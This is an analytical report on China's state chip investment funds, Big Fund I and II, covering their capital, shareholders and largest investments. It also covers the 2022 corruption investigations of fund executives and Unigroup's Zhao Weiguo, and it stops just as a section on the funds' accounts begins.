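# China's Big Fund I and II for integrated circuits: capital, investments and results

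## What the two funds are, and how much capital they have

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is the Chinese state's main vehicle for buying stakes in chip companies. The name covers three separate companies, founded in 2014, 2019 and 2024. The first two, Fund I and Fund II, share a manager and many shareholders, but each has its own capital and holdings.

Published sizes for Fund I range from just under 100 billion yuan to about $100 billion, for two reasons. First, the Big Fund has no website, and most of the hard figures about it come from the filings of listed companies that sell it shares or buy shares from it. Second, "size" can mean the share capital a fund registered, all the money it raised, the money it has invested, or what its stakes would sell for today, and these four numbers are quite different for Fund I.

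### From a guideline to a company

On 24 June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced guidelines for the chip industry. According to Xinhua's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014), they provided for a "leading group" of senior officials to steer policy and for a national investment fund, so that Chinese companies would catch up faster with the international leaders.

Fund I was founded three months later, on 26 September 2014, by nine shareholders who together subscribed 5.83 billion yuan. In December the shareholders raised the capital to 98.72 billion yuan and increased their number to sixteen. These figures come from SMIC's *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026). SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), had to trace the fund's history in May 2026, when it was buying Fund I's stake in a Beijing plant.

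The industry ministry announced the fund on 14 October, between those two steps. According to Xinhua's *China sets up investment fund for integrated circuit industry* (2014), the ministry said that the fund would invest in chip-making, with some money for design, equipment and materials, and would promote mergers. It also said that the fund would "operate under a corporate system", which in practice meant an unlisted joint-stock company with shareholders and a board. Fund II took the same form on 22 October 2019.

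The state bought shares instead of giving grants because it can sell shares and use the proceeds again. A review by the broker Tianfeng Securities, *复盘国家大基金投资路线*, published by the chip industry association SEMI, sets out the rules that Fund I followed: avoid venture capital, buy stakes in the leading firms at each stage of production, and plan the exit before buying. These rules were cautious for a fund meant to close a technology gap, and they favoured companies that were already large.

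*国家产业投资基金与企业创新*, a study of Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2019, treats the fund as a cross between a subsidy and financial capital. It argues that an institution that owns shares can reward a company's managers for investing in innovation, so the money comes with some pressure to use it well. The study compares companies before and after the fund's creation and finds that spending on innovation rose, mainly at large firms.

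The fund's share purchases only partly replaced government grants. Japan's trade ministry, METI, found that the fund's investments in Chinese companies were worth more than the government's subsidies to them.

Both funds hold only minority stakes in manufacturers. The one large exception in Fund I's portfolio at the end of 2025 was Xunxin (Shanghai) Investment, a wholly owned holding company through which it owns SMIC shares. Fund II's largest percentage stake was 38 percent of a China Resources chip company in Chongqing. Minority stakes leave others in charge of the factories and let the funds spread their money across more of them.

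### Who decides, and for how long

Central and local government bodies together hold more than 99 percent of the ordinary shares in each fund, but no single shareholder has a majority in either. SMIC's filing accurately describes Fund I both as having no controlling shareholder and, in a list of the ultimate owners of a different fund, as a state-controlled entity.

The board sets strategy and approves the large projects. Sino IC Capital, a management company that China Development Bank set up in August 2014, makes the investments and manages the money. For example, when Fund I bought shares in the foundry Hua Hong Semiconductor, the board approved the deal at its twentieth meeting, on 15 December 2017, and the fund issued a "major project" approval form the same day. The two sides signed the share agreement on 3 January 2018.

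China Development Bank, a state policy bank, has several roles in the funds. Its investment arm, CDB Capital, is the second-largest shareholder in both. The bank's group took a 45 percent stake in Sino IC Capital, and the bank is Fund I's custodian, which means it holds the fund's cash and securities. An outsider might want these roles to be more separate, especially after the 2022 investigations of Sino IC Capital executives.

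Like most private equity funds, each is meant to invest, then hold, then sell. SEMI dates Fund I's buying from September 2014 to May 2018. By 2024 it was selling, and the unaudited accounts in SMIC's filing show a net inflow of 16.4 billion yuan from investing activities that year. In October 2025 Fund I's shareholders voted to cut its registered capital by 18 billion yuan, to 80.72 billion, and the Beijing registry recorded the change on 26 December. The cut was probably meant to return money to shareholders, which a fund set up as a company can do by reducing its capital. Shanghai's own chip fund, in which Fund I holds a tenth, did this in 2024 and 2025.

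*China state backed fund to promote domestic integrated circuit industry established*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, lists Fund I's support as lapsing on 13 October 2023. The fund itself continued after that date, and its shareholders were still voting on its capital two years later.

Fund II is at an earlier stage. Its investment period is usually given as October 2019 to September 2024, but it spent a net 21.4 billion yuan on investing activities in 2025, so it seems to have continued investing after that period ended.

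### Registered, paid-in and raised capital

Registered capital is the share capital that a Chinese company records with the government registry. Shareholders commit to paying it, but may do so over several years. Paid-in capital is the part they have already paid. Raised capital is all the money that investors have committed, including any not included in registered capital.

Fund I raised more than its registered capital because it also issued preference shares, which are paid dividends before ordinary shares and usually carry no vote. The fund registered 98.72 billion yuan of ordinary shares and, SEMI reports, issued another 40 billion of preference shares. The total of about 138.7 billion was some 16 percent above the planned 120 billion. Press reports that call 138.7 billion the "registered capital" wrongly include the preference shares. The fund's October 2016 disclosure (国家集成电路产业投资基金,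 2016) lists registered capital of 98.72 billion yuan, and SMIC's filing lists the same figure for every year until the 2025 cut.

The finance ministry subscribed 36 billion yuan to Fund I, but its share of the fund depends on which capital figure is used.

- Against registered capital, 36 / 98.72 = 36.5 percent. This is the ministry's share of the ordinary stock, and so the better guide to its votes.
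- Against raised capital, 36 / 138.72 = 26 percent. This is its share of the money, provided that it bought none of the preference shares.

Neither percentage is wrong, but they should not appear in the same column. (A third figure, 36.74 percent, looks like a slip of the pen for 36.47.)

Fund II's registered and raised capital are the same, 204.15 billion yuan, but it is unclear how much of it the shareholders had paid in, and when. The fund's unaudited accounts can be used to estimate a maximum for the end of 2024. In 2025, financing activities brought in 21.0 billion yuan. Net assets rose by 19.5 billion, almost exactly that inflow minus the year's pre-tax loss of 1.5 billion, so the cash must have been shareholders' capital and not loans. If it was payment on existing subscriptions, the shareholders had paid in at most about 183 billion yuan, or 90 percent of what they had promised, by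 the end of 2024, more than five years after the fund was founded. The true figure may be lower, since the summary accounts do not separate paid-in capital from accumulated gains.

The $100 billion figure is close to the combined capital of all three Big Funds. Fund III is larger than the other two combined, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan according to TrendForce, a market research firm. METI converts Fund I's 138.7 billion yuan to $20.6 billion, and at that exchange rate $100 billion is about 670 billion yuan. Adding the 333 billion yuan that METI counts in local governments' chip funds to Fund I gives only about $70 billion.

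### The shareholders

The table gives subscriptions to ordinary shares, for Fund I after the capital increase of December 2014 and for Fund II at its founding.

| Shareholder | Fund I, billion yuan | Share | Fund II, billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | 36.0 | 36.5% | 22.5 | 11.0% |
| CDB Capital | 22.0 | 22.3% | 22.0 | 10.8% |
| China Tobacco | 11.0 | 11.1% | 15.0 | 7.3% |
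| Beijing E-Town Capital | 10.0 | 10.1% | 10.0 | 4.9% |
| China Mobile (in Fund II through a subsidiary) | 5.0 | 5.1% | 10.0 | 4.9% |
| Shanghai Guosheng | 5.0 | 5.1% | 15.0 | 7.3% |
| Wuhan (a different city company in each fund) | 5.0 | 5.1% | 15.0 | 7.3% |
| Zhejiang Fuzhe | – | – | 15.0 | 7.3% |
| Chongqing strategic industries fund | – | – | 15.0 | 7.3% |
| Chengdu Tianfu Guoji | – | – | 15.0 | 7.3% |
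| Anhui (two partnerships) | – | – | 15.0 | 7.3% |
| Jiangsu Jiequan | – | – | 10.0 | 4.9% |
| Beijing Guoyi Hospital | – | – | 10.0 | 4.9% |
| Others (9 in Fund I, 13 in Fund II) | 4.7 | 4.8% | 14.7 | 7.2% |
| **Total** | **98.72** | **100%** | **204.15** | **100%** |

Fund I cut its capital in 2025, reducing every shareholder's holding in proportion. The ministry now holds 29.4 billion yuan of shares, which is still 36.5 percent of the fund.

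Sayari's *Inside China's Largest Semiconductor Investment Fund*, a blog post by a company that sells corporate ownership data, ranks CDB Capital first among the owners and China Tobacco second, which differs from the register. It also gives China Mobile and the defence electronics group CETC a combined share of about ten percent, compared with 5.6 percent in the register. Without the finance ministry, the register's order matches Sayari's and the pair's share rises to nearly nine percent, so perhaps Sayari's data covered only shareholders that are companies. The ministry is the largest shareholder in both funds, though in Fund II by only half a billion yuan.

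### From central to local money

The larger change between the funds is in how much of the capital came from central and local investors. In Fund I, central government bodies and companies subscribed 78.3 billion yuan, or 79 percent of the registered capital, and three local investors, from Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan, subscribed 20 billion, or 20 percent. In Fund II, the central contribution fell slightly, to 72.5 billion, while the local one rose to about 131 billion, or 64 percent. The most doubtful entry in the local total is the Beijing hospital company; without it, the local share is 59 percent. Provinces and cities therefore account for all of the growth in capital between the funds.

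Other published figures show a smaller shift, from 20 percent local money to 46 percent. They put local money in Fund I at 28 billion yuan, while the register lists 20 billion. The higher figure seems to come from applying the local share of registered capital, 20.26 percent, to the 138.7 billion yuan raised, which is correct only if local investors bought preference shares in the same proportion.

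For Fund II, the same set of figures shows 93 billion yuan from local investors and just 12.38 billion from the finance ministry. The register lists 22.5 billion for the ministry, both at the founding in 2019 and at the end of 2025. The lower numbers may count only money paid in by some date, though this is a guess. On that reading, the ministry had paid in 55 percent of its registered 22.5 billion, and local investors 71 percent of their 131 billion. The 46 percent local share would then be paid-in money divided by registered capital, which understates the true share.

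Private investors own very little of either fund. Shareholders outside central and local government, including Sino IC Capital, together hold 0.4 percent of Fund I's ordinary shares and 0.3 percent of Fund II's. TrendForce, citing the *Commercial Times*, says the Big Fund aims to use fiscal money to draw in private capital. Any private money it has attracted must have gone into sub-funds (smaller funds in which the Big Fund is one of several investors) or into the chip companies themselves.

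The evidence that Fund II favored the provinces that invested in it is suggestive at best, though a province that puts 15 billion yuan into a national fund would naturally hope to get factories in return. At the end of 2025 Fund II held more than 30 percent of five companies: two in Chongqing, two in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, and one in Hefei, the capital of Anhui. Chongqing, Zhejiang and Anhui were all among the fund's large shareholders, but so were most of the places in China suited to a chip plant. The percentages also don't show how much money Fund II invested, since a large stake in a small company can be worth less than a small stake in a big one.

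## How much was invested, and in which companies

The most useful estimates of invested capital come from Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that tracks private equity. It estimates that Fund I invested 119.94 billion yuan, or 86 percent of the 138.7 billion it raised, and that Fund II invested 83.11 billion, or 41 percent of its 204.15 billion. Fund I's investment period ended in September 2019 and Fund II's in September 2024, though the Fund II figure may stop earlier.

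The Fund II figure is probably too low. The same data show 105 billion yuan from the finance ministry and local investors. If that money has been paid in, these two groups alone had given the fund 22 billion yuan more than it had supposedly invested. Fund II also seems to collect money from its shareholders roughly when it needs it, since it took in almost as much as it spent in 2025, so it would have little reason to leave tens of billions idle.

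Adding the net 21.4 billion yuan spent in 2025 to Zero2IPO's count gives about 105 billion yuan by the end of that year, or 51 percent of Fund II's capital. This is a cautious estimate, and the true figure could be much higher.

### Why the estimates differ

The most common mistake is to report money raised as money invested. Tianfeng Securities gives Fund I's "total investment" as 138.7 billion yuan, which is the amount it raised. Lizzi C. Lee's *China's Big Fund 3.0* calls the launch of Fund III "a hefty investment of 340 billion yuan", but a newly launched fund has not yet invested its capital.

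The largest error of this kind is in MERICS's *Semiconductors*, a web page by a Berlin institute that studies China. It puts China's investment through the Big Fund since 2014 at "more than CNY 686 billion". The capital of the three funds adds up to almost exactly that:

138.7 + 204.15 + 344 = 686.85 billion yuan

MERICS's figure of 686 billion yuan is therefore right only if all three funds have spent everything they raised. On the cautious estimate, Funds I and II invested about 225 billion yuan, a third of that total. Fund III has made investments too, but the deals with published prices in TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) are worth 300 million and 450 million yuan. MERICS also describes the 686 billion as separate from local government support, although local investors subscribed about 150 billion yuan of the capital of Funds I and II. The page's timeline overstates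 Funds II and III tenfold, at 2 trillion and 3.4 trillion yuan, though the euro amounts beside them are about right.

Estimates that do count investments still differ, partly because a fund may promise money years before paying it, and some of the promised money is never paid. In 2015, for example, Fund I agreed to put 1 billion yuan into a Beijing sub-fund for chip manufacturing and equipment, but in 2019 the partners cut that to 704 million.

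A second problem is that adding a sub-fund's share purchases to Fund I's payment into that sub-fund counts some money twice and credits Fund I with other investors' money. Fund I joined three sub-funds run with Beijing and Shanghai, and set up others with the display maker BOE, with SMIC and with the chipmaker Sanan.

The number of companies depends even more on how many layers of ownership are counted. Tianfeng Securities counted 23 companies with publicly known investments in 2019, and about 70 projects. Sayari found 74 direct holdings, some of them investment funds, plus 762 more companies one level below those and 1,957 two levels below. More than half of the indirect holdings had names with no reference to electronics or semiconductors. The gap between 23 and 74 suggests that a tally of announced deals misses some of the money.

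Reinvestment could instead push total purchases above the capital raised, because a fund that sells one stake and buys another with the proceeds invests the same yuan twice. Fund I probably reinvested little, because it made most of its purchases before its large sales began.

Not all the money Fund I invested went to chip companies. It sometimes bought new shares, which gave the company cash, but it also sometimes bought existing shares from another owner, who kept the money. Zero2IPO's total therefore overstates what Fund I added to the industry's budget for factories and research.

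### Fund I's portfolio

Manufacturing took 67 percent of Fund I's investment, chip design 17 percent, packaging and testing 10 percent, and equipment and materials 6 percent, according to Tianfeng Securities. Applied to Zero2IPO's total, these shares come to about 80 billion yuan for manufacturing and 7 billion for equipment and materials. The low figure for equipment looks worse now than in 2019 because US export controls have cut China off from critical foreign machines.

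The fund closely followed its rule of backing the leaders, putting 70 percent of the money into companies ranked in the top three of their segment. In packaging, it invested in all three leaders, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. JCET bought the Singaporean packager STATS ChipPAC in 2015, and Tongfu bought two plants, in Suzhou and Penang, from the American chip designer AMD. No Chinese equipment maker was of comparable size, so the fund promoted the merger of two Beijing firms into Naura, which became China's largest chip equipment maker.

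The fund's investments are harder to reconcile with the rule against venture capital. Its largest, nearly 19 billion yuan, went to YMTC, a maker of NAND memory chips founded in 2016 with the fund's money. YMTC developed its first product, a 32-layer chip, in late 2017 and began volume production in 2018. In practice, the rule seems to have kept the fund from investing in small companies but not in unproven technology.

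The fund could plan its exit more easily from listed companies, because it could sell their shares on the market. Fund I invested nearly 9 billion yuan in one such company, Sanan, to help it move into compound semiconductors, which are made from materials such as gallium arsenide instead of silicon. Of this, 1.6 billion yuan was for a project to make communications chips.

The table lists the largest known investments of both funds. Dollar amounts use exchange rates of about 6.7 yuan per dollar for Fund I and 7.1 for Fund II.

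| Recipient | Fund | Year | Sum, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | I | from 2016 | about 19 |
| SMIC, all investments together | I | to 2019 | about 16 |
| Sanan | I | to 2019 | about 9 |
| Hua Hong's plant in Wuxi | I | 2018 | about 6 ($0.92 billion) |
| Changxin Xinqiao | II | 2023 | 14.56 |
| YMTC | II | 2023 | about 13 |
| SMIC's plant in Shanghai | II | 2020 | 10.7 ($1.5 billion) |
| CXMT | II | before 2026 | 5 to 14 (estimate) |
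| Hua Hong's share issue | II | 2023 | up to 3 |

The four Fund I entries add up to about 50 billion yuan, or two fifths of everything it invested.

### Fund II's portfolio

In 2019 Tianfeng Securities expected Fund II to spend more on design and to support equipment and materials. TrendForce, citing the financial news site Anue, reports that the fund put more emphasis on the supply chain while still giving priority to chip plants. The broker CSC Financial estimated that 75 percent of the fund's money had gone into plants by 2022. That is a larger share than Fund I's 67 percent, if the two brokers defined their categories in the same way. In 2023 the fund made its two biggest known investments, both in memory chip manufacturing.

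Fund II invested 14.56 billion yuan in Changxin Xinqiao for 33.15 percent of its registered capital, according to company registration records. Changxin Xinqiao is a memory company in Hefei linked to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Fund II also invested about 13 billion yuan in YMTC. By 2026, Fund I held 11.97 percent of YMTC and Fund II held 11.38 percent, according to figures cited by TrendForce.

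By the published sums, Fund II's investment of $1.5 billion (10.7 billion yuan) in SMIC was its third largest, behind Changxin Xinqiao and YMTC. TrendForce also repeats Anue's claim that it was the largest. That may have been true when Fund II made the investment in 2020, as part of a joint investment of about $2.2 billion in SMIC's Shanghai plant. However, the Changxin Xinqiao figure is a commitment recorded in the company register, and Fund II could pay it in stages.

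Fund II also owns shares in CXMT itself. It held 8.73 percent before the company listed in July 2026, according to Ifeng Tech's *长鑫科技背后的国资版图* (2026). The share counts in *Caijing* magazine's *谁在托举长鑫？* (2026) imply that CXMT then had about 60 billion shares, so Fund II owned roughly 5.3 billion of them. Prices in other investors' rounds give a range for what it paid:

- In June 2025, in the last round before the listing, Alibaba's cloud company paid 2.63 yuan a share. At that price Fund II's stake would have cost 13.8 billion yuan.
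- The insurer China Life invested in 2020, and a person familiar with that deal put its gain at nearly fifty times. With the shares at about 49 yuan after the listing, that means a purchase price of about 1 yuan, or some 5 billion for a stake the size of Fund II's.

An investor who joined in 2021 recalls that the Big Fund was one of CXMT's backers at the time. If Fund II bought most of its shares around then, it probably paid an amount in the lower half of the range.

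### One investment, step by step

SMIC's 2026 filing traces every capital increase at its Beijing subsidiary, SMNC, which makes SMNC the best documented of Fund I's large investments.

SMIC and two Beijing state companies founded SMNC in July 2013, more than a year before Fund I existed. They committed $1.2 billion of registered capital, including $660 million from SMIC and its Beijing subsidiary. In December 2014 one of the state companies, Zhongguancun Development, transferred a 36 percent stake to the Beijing sub-fund that Fund I would later join. The sub-fund paid nothing for the stake but took over the obligation to pay $432 million of capital into SMNC.

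Fund I invested in SMNC in the first half of 2016, when the company doubled its registered capital to $2.4 billion. The fund subscribed $636 million of the increase for a 26.5 percent stake, and had paid in full by 30 June.

In August 2017 the shareholders agreed to double the capital again, to $4.8 billion. Fund I promised another $900 million, an SMIC holding company $1,224 million, and Beijing E-Town Capital $276 million. Fund I's stake was now

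(636 + 900) / 4,800 = 32 percent.

At first Fund I paid only a quarter of the new sum. By December 2017 it had promised SMNC a total of $1,536 million but paid $861 million, so an estimate based on promises would have been almost 80 percent higher than one based on payments. It finished paying in December 2019. The full $1,536 million is about 10 billion yuan, so this one plant would account for most of the 16 billion yuan that Tianfeng Securities counts for SMIC.

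Besides its direct 32 percent stake in SMNC, Fund I owns 1.6 percent indirectly through the Beijing sub-fund. Fund I holds 17.94 percent of the sub-fund, which holds 9 percent of SMNC.

### Money from other investors

Supporters of the Big Fund often argue that each yuan it invested drew in several more. Caixin Global's *How to Better Mobilize Private Investment in the Chip Sector* (2024) also credits the fund with having "leveraged greater social capital". In Chinese finance, "social capital" means money from outside the government budget, which can include money from state-owned companies, so the claim could be true even if very little of the money were private.

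For SMNC, the ratio depends heavily on which money one counts. The other shareholders put in $3,264 million against Fund I's $1,536 million, or $2.13 per Fund I dollar, but they had committed $1.2 billion of this before Fund I bought in. In the rounds in which Fund I took part, the others added $1.34 per Fund I dollar. Of this, $1.16 came from SMIC companies that already owned the plant and 18 cents from E-Town, the only new outside investor.

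E-Town belongs to the Beijing government, owns a tenth of Fund I and is a partner in the Beijing sub-fund through another of its vehicles, so it helped finance the same plant through three routes. Apart from the sub-fund, the other outside shareholders were also state bodies. About 94 percent of the sub-fund's capital came from Fund I and vehicles backed by Beijing state companies. Any sizeable private contribution to SMNC must have come through SMIC, which is listed and has no controlling shareholder. SMIC's largest shareholder is a state-owned telecoms group with 15 percent, and stock market investors own much of the rest.

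Counting loans can make the ratio look far higher. In 2013, SMNC's founders planned a total investment of $3.59 billion, three times the registered capital, and borrowing normally covers such a gap. Counting a project's whole budget can therefore give "several yuan" for each yuan of shares, but SMNC's plan had that ratio before Fund I existed.

Local chip funds are another possible source of the claim. Tianfeng Securities put their combined target at 300 billion yuan in 2019, more than twice what Fund I raised. Fund I may well have encouraged provinces and cities to set up these funds, but their money came mostly from government, and the 300 billion yuan was a target rather than the amount raised. Local governments have also financed large projects without the Big Fund. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, a page of news headlines, reports that YMTC started a $2.9 billion project in September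 2025 with state investors from Hubei province and "no Big Fund in sight".

In 2016, three years before Fund II was founded, the Hefei government put up 14.4 billion of the initial 18 billion yuan for CXMT, and the chip designer GigaDevice supplied the other 3.6 billion. Ifeng Tech calculates that state bodies of Hefei and Anhui province owned 45 percent of the company just before its listing, five times Fund II's share. *Caijing* reports that most of the money CXMT raised before listing came from state-linked institutions.

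CXMT offers some direct evidence that state backing attracted other investors. The investment firm Ningbo Yanchuang put 1.32 billion yuan into CXMT in 2021. Guo Chengwei, a partner at the firm, told *Caijing* that support from Hefei and the Big Fund was one of the firm's reasons. He said this after CXMT's shares had risen sharply, and part of the firm's money came from local governments in Ningbo. Alibaba's cloud company is a clearer case of private money, but it invested its 6.1 billion yuan in June 2025, nine years after Hefei's first investment.

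## The corruption investigations of 2022

Between July and September 2022, investigators opened cases against the president of the Big Fund, the former head of Sino IC Capital and four other current or former executives of that company. The Communist Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, China's main anti-corruption body, announced five of the six cases. The business magazine Caixin reported the sixth, and a seventh at an associated fund.

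### Who came under investigation

Caixin named at least two of the people under investigation before the commission did. On 28 July, Caixin's *Head of China's Biggest Chip Investment Fund Under Probe* (2022) cited several unnamed people who said that Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, was under investigation and out of contact. The commission confirmed the case two days later. According to Bloomberg's *China Probes Head of State Chip Fund on Serious Law Violation*, the team the commission had sent to the industry ministry was reviewing Ding. According to South China Morning Post's *China's state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*, Caixin named Yang Zhengfan, a deputy division head at Sino IC Capital, on 31 July, nine days before the official notice.

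This record lends some weight to Caixin's *Another ‘Big Fund’ Honcho Under Corruption Probe* (2022), which cited unnamed sources in reporting that the authorities had detained Ren Kai on 15 September. TechNode's *China’s investigation into semiconductor Big Fund continues* (2022) carried the report about Wang Wenzhong in English and also credits Caixin.

| Person | Post | Made public in 2022 | Source |
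|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Jun | President of Sino IC Capital, 2014 to 2020 | 15 July | Commission |
| Ding Wenwu | President of the fund | 28 July | Caixin; commission on 30 July |
| Wang Wenzhong | Partner at Hongtai Fund, a Shenzhen fund attached to the Big Fund | 30 or 31 July | Caixin, cited by TechNode |
| Yang Zhengfan | Deputy head of Sino IC Capital's third investment division | 31 July | Caixin; commission on 9 August |
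| Du Yang | Former director at Sino IC Capital | 9 August | Commission |
| Liu Yang | Former head of Sino IC Capital's second investment division | 9 August | Commission |
| Ren Kai | Vice president of Sino IC Capital | 15 September | Caixin |

Some reports call Lu the former head of the fund, but he ran its management company, while Ding ran the fund itself.

The commission gave almost no details. It suspected most of the executives of "serious violations of discipline and laws", its usual phrase for corruption. It mentioned only violations of laws for Liu Yang because he was not a party member, according to Global Times' *Three executives at Chinese IC investment fund management firm* (2022).

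Published counts of the cases differ slightly. On 9 August, the South China Morning Post's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe* counted at least five people connected to the fund, which matches the commission's notices. A day later, Caixin's *'Big Fund' Graft Probe Ensnares Three More Individuals* (2022) counted six at the fund and its manager, plus several others at companies the fund had invested in.

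### Lu Jun's trial

Lu came to Sino IC Capital from China Development Bank, where he had been deputy head of the Shanghai branch and a vice president of CDB Capital. In January 2023 the commission announced that the party had expelled him. The commission suspected him of taking bribes, embezzling public funds and abusing his position, and handed his case to prosecutors, according to Caixin's *Ex-Manager of China’s Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Handed Over to Prosecutors* (2023).

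Lu did not go on trial until 26 November 2025, at the intermediate court in Baishan, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. Prosecutors accused him of taking more than 700 million yuan in bribes. Caixin's *路军案庭审半年等待宣判* (2026) describes him as lively, with an answer ready each time the prosecutor finished speaking. Lu said that the fund had already made 100 billion yuan by the time he left, and that many of its companies had yet to list on the stock market. The fund's profits do not rebut a bribery charge, and much of the 100 billion was probably paper gains, since the fund's large sales came later. He was still waiting for a verdict in July 2026, and none seems to have followed by early December.

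Ding's case is harder to trace. In 2026, China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* described both Ding and Lu as still awaiting trial. Lu had already appeared in court by then, so the description of Ding may also be out of date.

### Tsinghua Unigroup and Zhao Weiguo

In July 2022 investigators were also looking into Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup. Unigroup had unusually close ties to the Big Fund. One of its subsidiaries signed Fund I's founding agreement in September 2014, Fund I invested in companies that Unigroup had founded or bought, and another Unigroup subsidiary ran a joint venture with a company linked to the fund.

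Unigroup began in 1988 as a company for turning Tsinghua University's research into products. Zhao bought a large stake in 2009 and became chairman a year later, as Xiao recounts in *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*. He then built a chip group by buying other companies:

- In 2013 Unigroup paid $1.78 billion for Spreadtrum, a Chinese designer of phone chips that was listed in New York.
- In 2014 it bought Spreadtrum's rival RDA, and later merged the two into a company now called UNISOC.
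- In 2015 it paid about $2.3 billion for 51 percent of the network equipment maker H3C and for Hewlett-Packard's server, storage and technology services businesses in China.

Zhao also tried to buy the American companies Micron and Western Digital, but the US government's security concerns stopped both deals in 2015. Similar concerns ended his bids for chip packaging companies in Taiwan. In 2016 Unigroup founded YMTC, with Fund I as an investor.

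Unigroup borrowed heavily to pay for its expansion, and many of its businesses used up cash without earning much. By November 2020, when it first defaulted on a bond, it owed more than 200 billion yuan. It entered a bankruptcy reorganisation in 2021, and a consortium led by Beijing Zhiguangxin Holding took control in 2022.

The amount the Big Fund had at stake is difficult to establish. Xiao cites reports that Unigroup received 150 billion yuan from China Development Bank and the fund in 2017, but does not say how much came from each. Fund I raised less than that in total, so if Unigroup ever received the full sum, the bank must have provided much of it.

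Fund I invested nearly 19 billion yuan in YMTC, about a sixth of its total investment. It also financed UNISOC, according to TechNode's *China’s semiconductor Big Fund executive Ding Wenwu reportedly under investigation* (2022). Shares in these subsidiaries were safer than loans to the parent company, because a bankrupt parent's creditors can claim its shares in a subsidiary but not those of other investors. Fund I still had a stake in YMTC in 2026.

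Prosecutors charged Zhao in 2023, and on 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve and fined him 12 million yuan. The death sentence becomes life imprisonment if he commits no further crimes during the reprieve (The Standard, *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*). According to Xiao, Zhao avoided a harsher sentence by confessing and returning his illegal gains, and could leave prison in as little as 15 years.

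The court found that Zhao had used his position between 2014 and 2021 to steer business and assets to his associates. It put the state assets illegally obtained at more than 470 million yuan, other losses to the state at more than 890 million, and losses to a listed company at more than 46 million. The total, about 1.4 billion yuan, is less than 1 percent of Unigroup's debt when it defaulted, so Zhao's crimes explain little of the collapse. Xiao suspects that the court's figures capture only a fraction of the waste and corruption under Zhao, which is plausible, but he doesn't estimate the rest.

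### One manager and many boards

The cases drew attention to how much depended on a few people at Sino IC Capital. The company was Fund I's only manager, so shareholders could not compare its prices and results with those of another manager.

The manager's discretion mattered most in deals for unlisted companies, whose shares have no market price. A manager can favour the other side by agreeing to pay too much, and an outsider will struggle to prove it. The risk is greatest when a fund buys existing shares, because the seller, rather than the company, keeps the money.

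The executives also sat on the boards of companies that the fund had financed. Yang Zhengfan, who was 41 and only the deputy head of a division, was vice chair of the wafer maker National Silicon Industry Group and a director of more than ten companies, as Qian reports in *Three Execs at National IC Fund Manager Are Probed* (2022). These included AMEC, which makes machines for etching chips. Yang also sat on the board and strategic committee of Naura, which competes with AMEC in that market. A 2020 SMIC filing lists Lu Jun and Ren Kai as directors of the foundry.

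Large investors often ask for board seats because directors can see a company's accounts and question its managers. At the Big Fund, the people meant to oversee the companies had also helped choose them and could gain personally from their success. The South China Morning Post notes that some Big Fund executives, along with company founders, had become wealthy when state-backed companies listed on the stock market. These gains were not necessarily illegal, but they gave executives a reason to prefer companies that could list soon.

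Du Yang was the legal representative of Sino IC Leasing, which leased equipment and had invested in nearly 30 firms since 2017. Another executive, Yang, also had links to the company. Sino IC Leasing and a Unigroup subsidiary jointly owned UNIC Capital Management, where Du was also the legal representative. Zhao was a director of UNIC when it began in 2016, and Lu was a director from June 2018 to August 2021.

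An industry insider told Qian that the cases against Zhao and the fund's executives were probably connected. The joint venture makes a connection more plausible, and courts in Jilin handled both Zhao's case and Lu's, but neither fact shows that the two men committed crimes together. As of August 2022, the authorities had not said whether any of the cases were related.

### The pause and the new leadership

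Qian reported in *China’s Chip Industry Could Be Shaken Up by State Fund Chief's Probe* (2022) that industry insiders worried at first about the effect on the whole sector. The companies tried to calm investors. AMEC said the case against Yang would not affect its operations or finances, and Naura told the Shenzhen exchange that it had learned of the case from the commission's website.

The fund paused new investments after the arrests, and Zhang Xin took over as its head in March 2023. The pause was short, since Fund II made large investments in YMTC and Changxin Xinqiao that same year. The fund's strategy changed less than its leadership, as both investments were again minority stakes in manufacturers.

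It is less clear whether the scandal changed how the money is managed. Sino IC Capital was already only one of Fund II's managers in August 2022, so that arrangement cannot have been a response to the cases. Semiconductor investors cited by China Policy expect the crackdown to make Fund III more cautious. They also expect it to concentrate on materials, equipment and other technologies that China has trouble obtaining, though US export controls alone would be enough to explain that choice.

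### Waste or personal enrichment

When the first cases became public, the South China Morning Post suggested that the scandal could be as big as the Hanxin affair of 2006, in which a supposedly home-grown chip turned out to be a fake. It also cited Unigroup's debts as a sign that the fund's money was not always well spent. Global Times, a state newspaper, presented the investigations as "rooting out bad actors" so that the chip industry could develop on a healthier basis, implying that the portfolio was sound and a few people had enriched themselves.

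The seniority of the suspects is evidence against the milder view. They included the fund's president, the first president of its management company, a vice president, and senior staff from two investment divisions. Corruption at that level could have affected a large part of the portfolio.

The 700 million yuan in Lu's case can support either view. It equals only 0.6 percent of what Fund I invested, but a bribe is usually a small part of the deal it is meant to secure. If the bribes averaged 1 percent of the value of the deals, the deals would have been worth 70 billion yuan, more than half of Fund I's investments. If they averaged 10 percent, the deals would have been worth 7 billion yuan. Some of the money could also have come from business unrelated to the fund.

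Bribery does not prove that the funds wasted money, since a deal won with a bribe may still be a good investment and honest managers can also waste a great deal. Unigroup is the best evidence of large-scale waste, but it paid for its expansion mainly by borrowing, and YMTC, where Fund I had most at stake, survived Unigroup's bankruptcy. The comparison with Hanxin also looks weak, because the known accusations concern bribes, embezzlement and favours to associates, not fake technology. On the published evidence, personal enrichment better explains the criminal cases, though it reached too high in the organisation to be dismissed as the work of a few bad actors.

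## What the stakes are worth, and what the chip industry gained

The Big Fund could succeed by selling stakes for more than it paid (a realised gain), by holding stakes that have risen in price (a paper gain), or by leaving China with a stronger chip industry. By December 2026 the two funds had very large paper gains, most of them from one company.

### The accounts

The most complete figures for Fund I are the unaudited accounts in SMIC's filing of May 2026, which run to the end of 2024.

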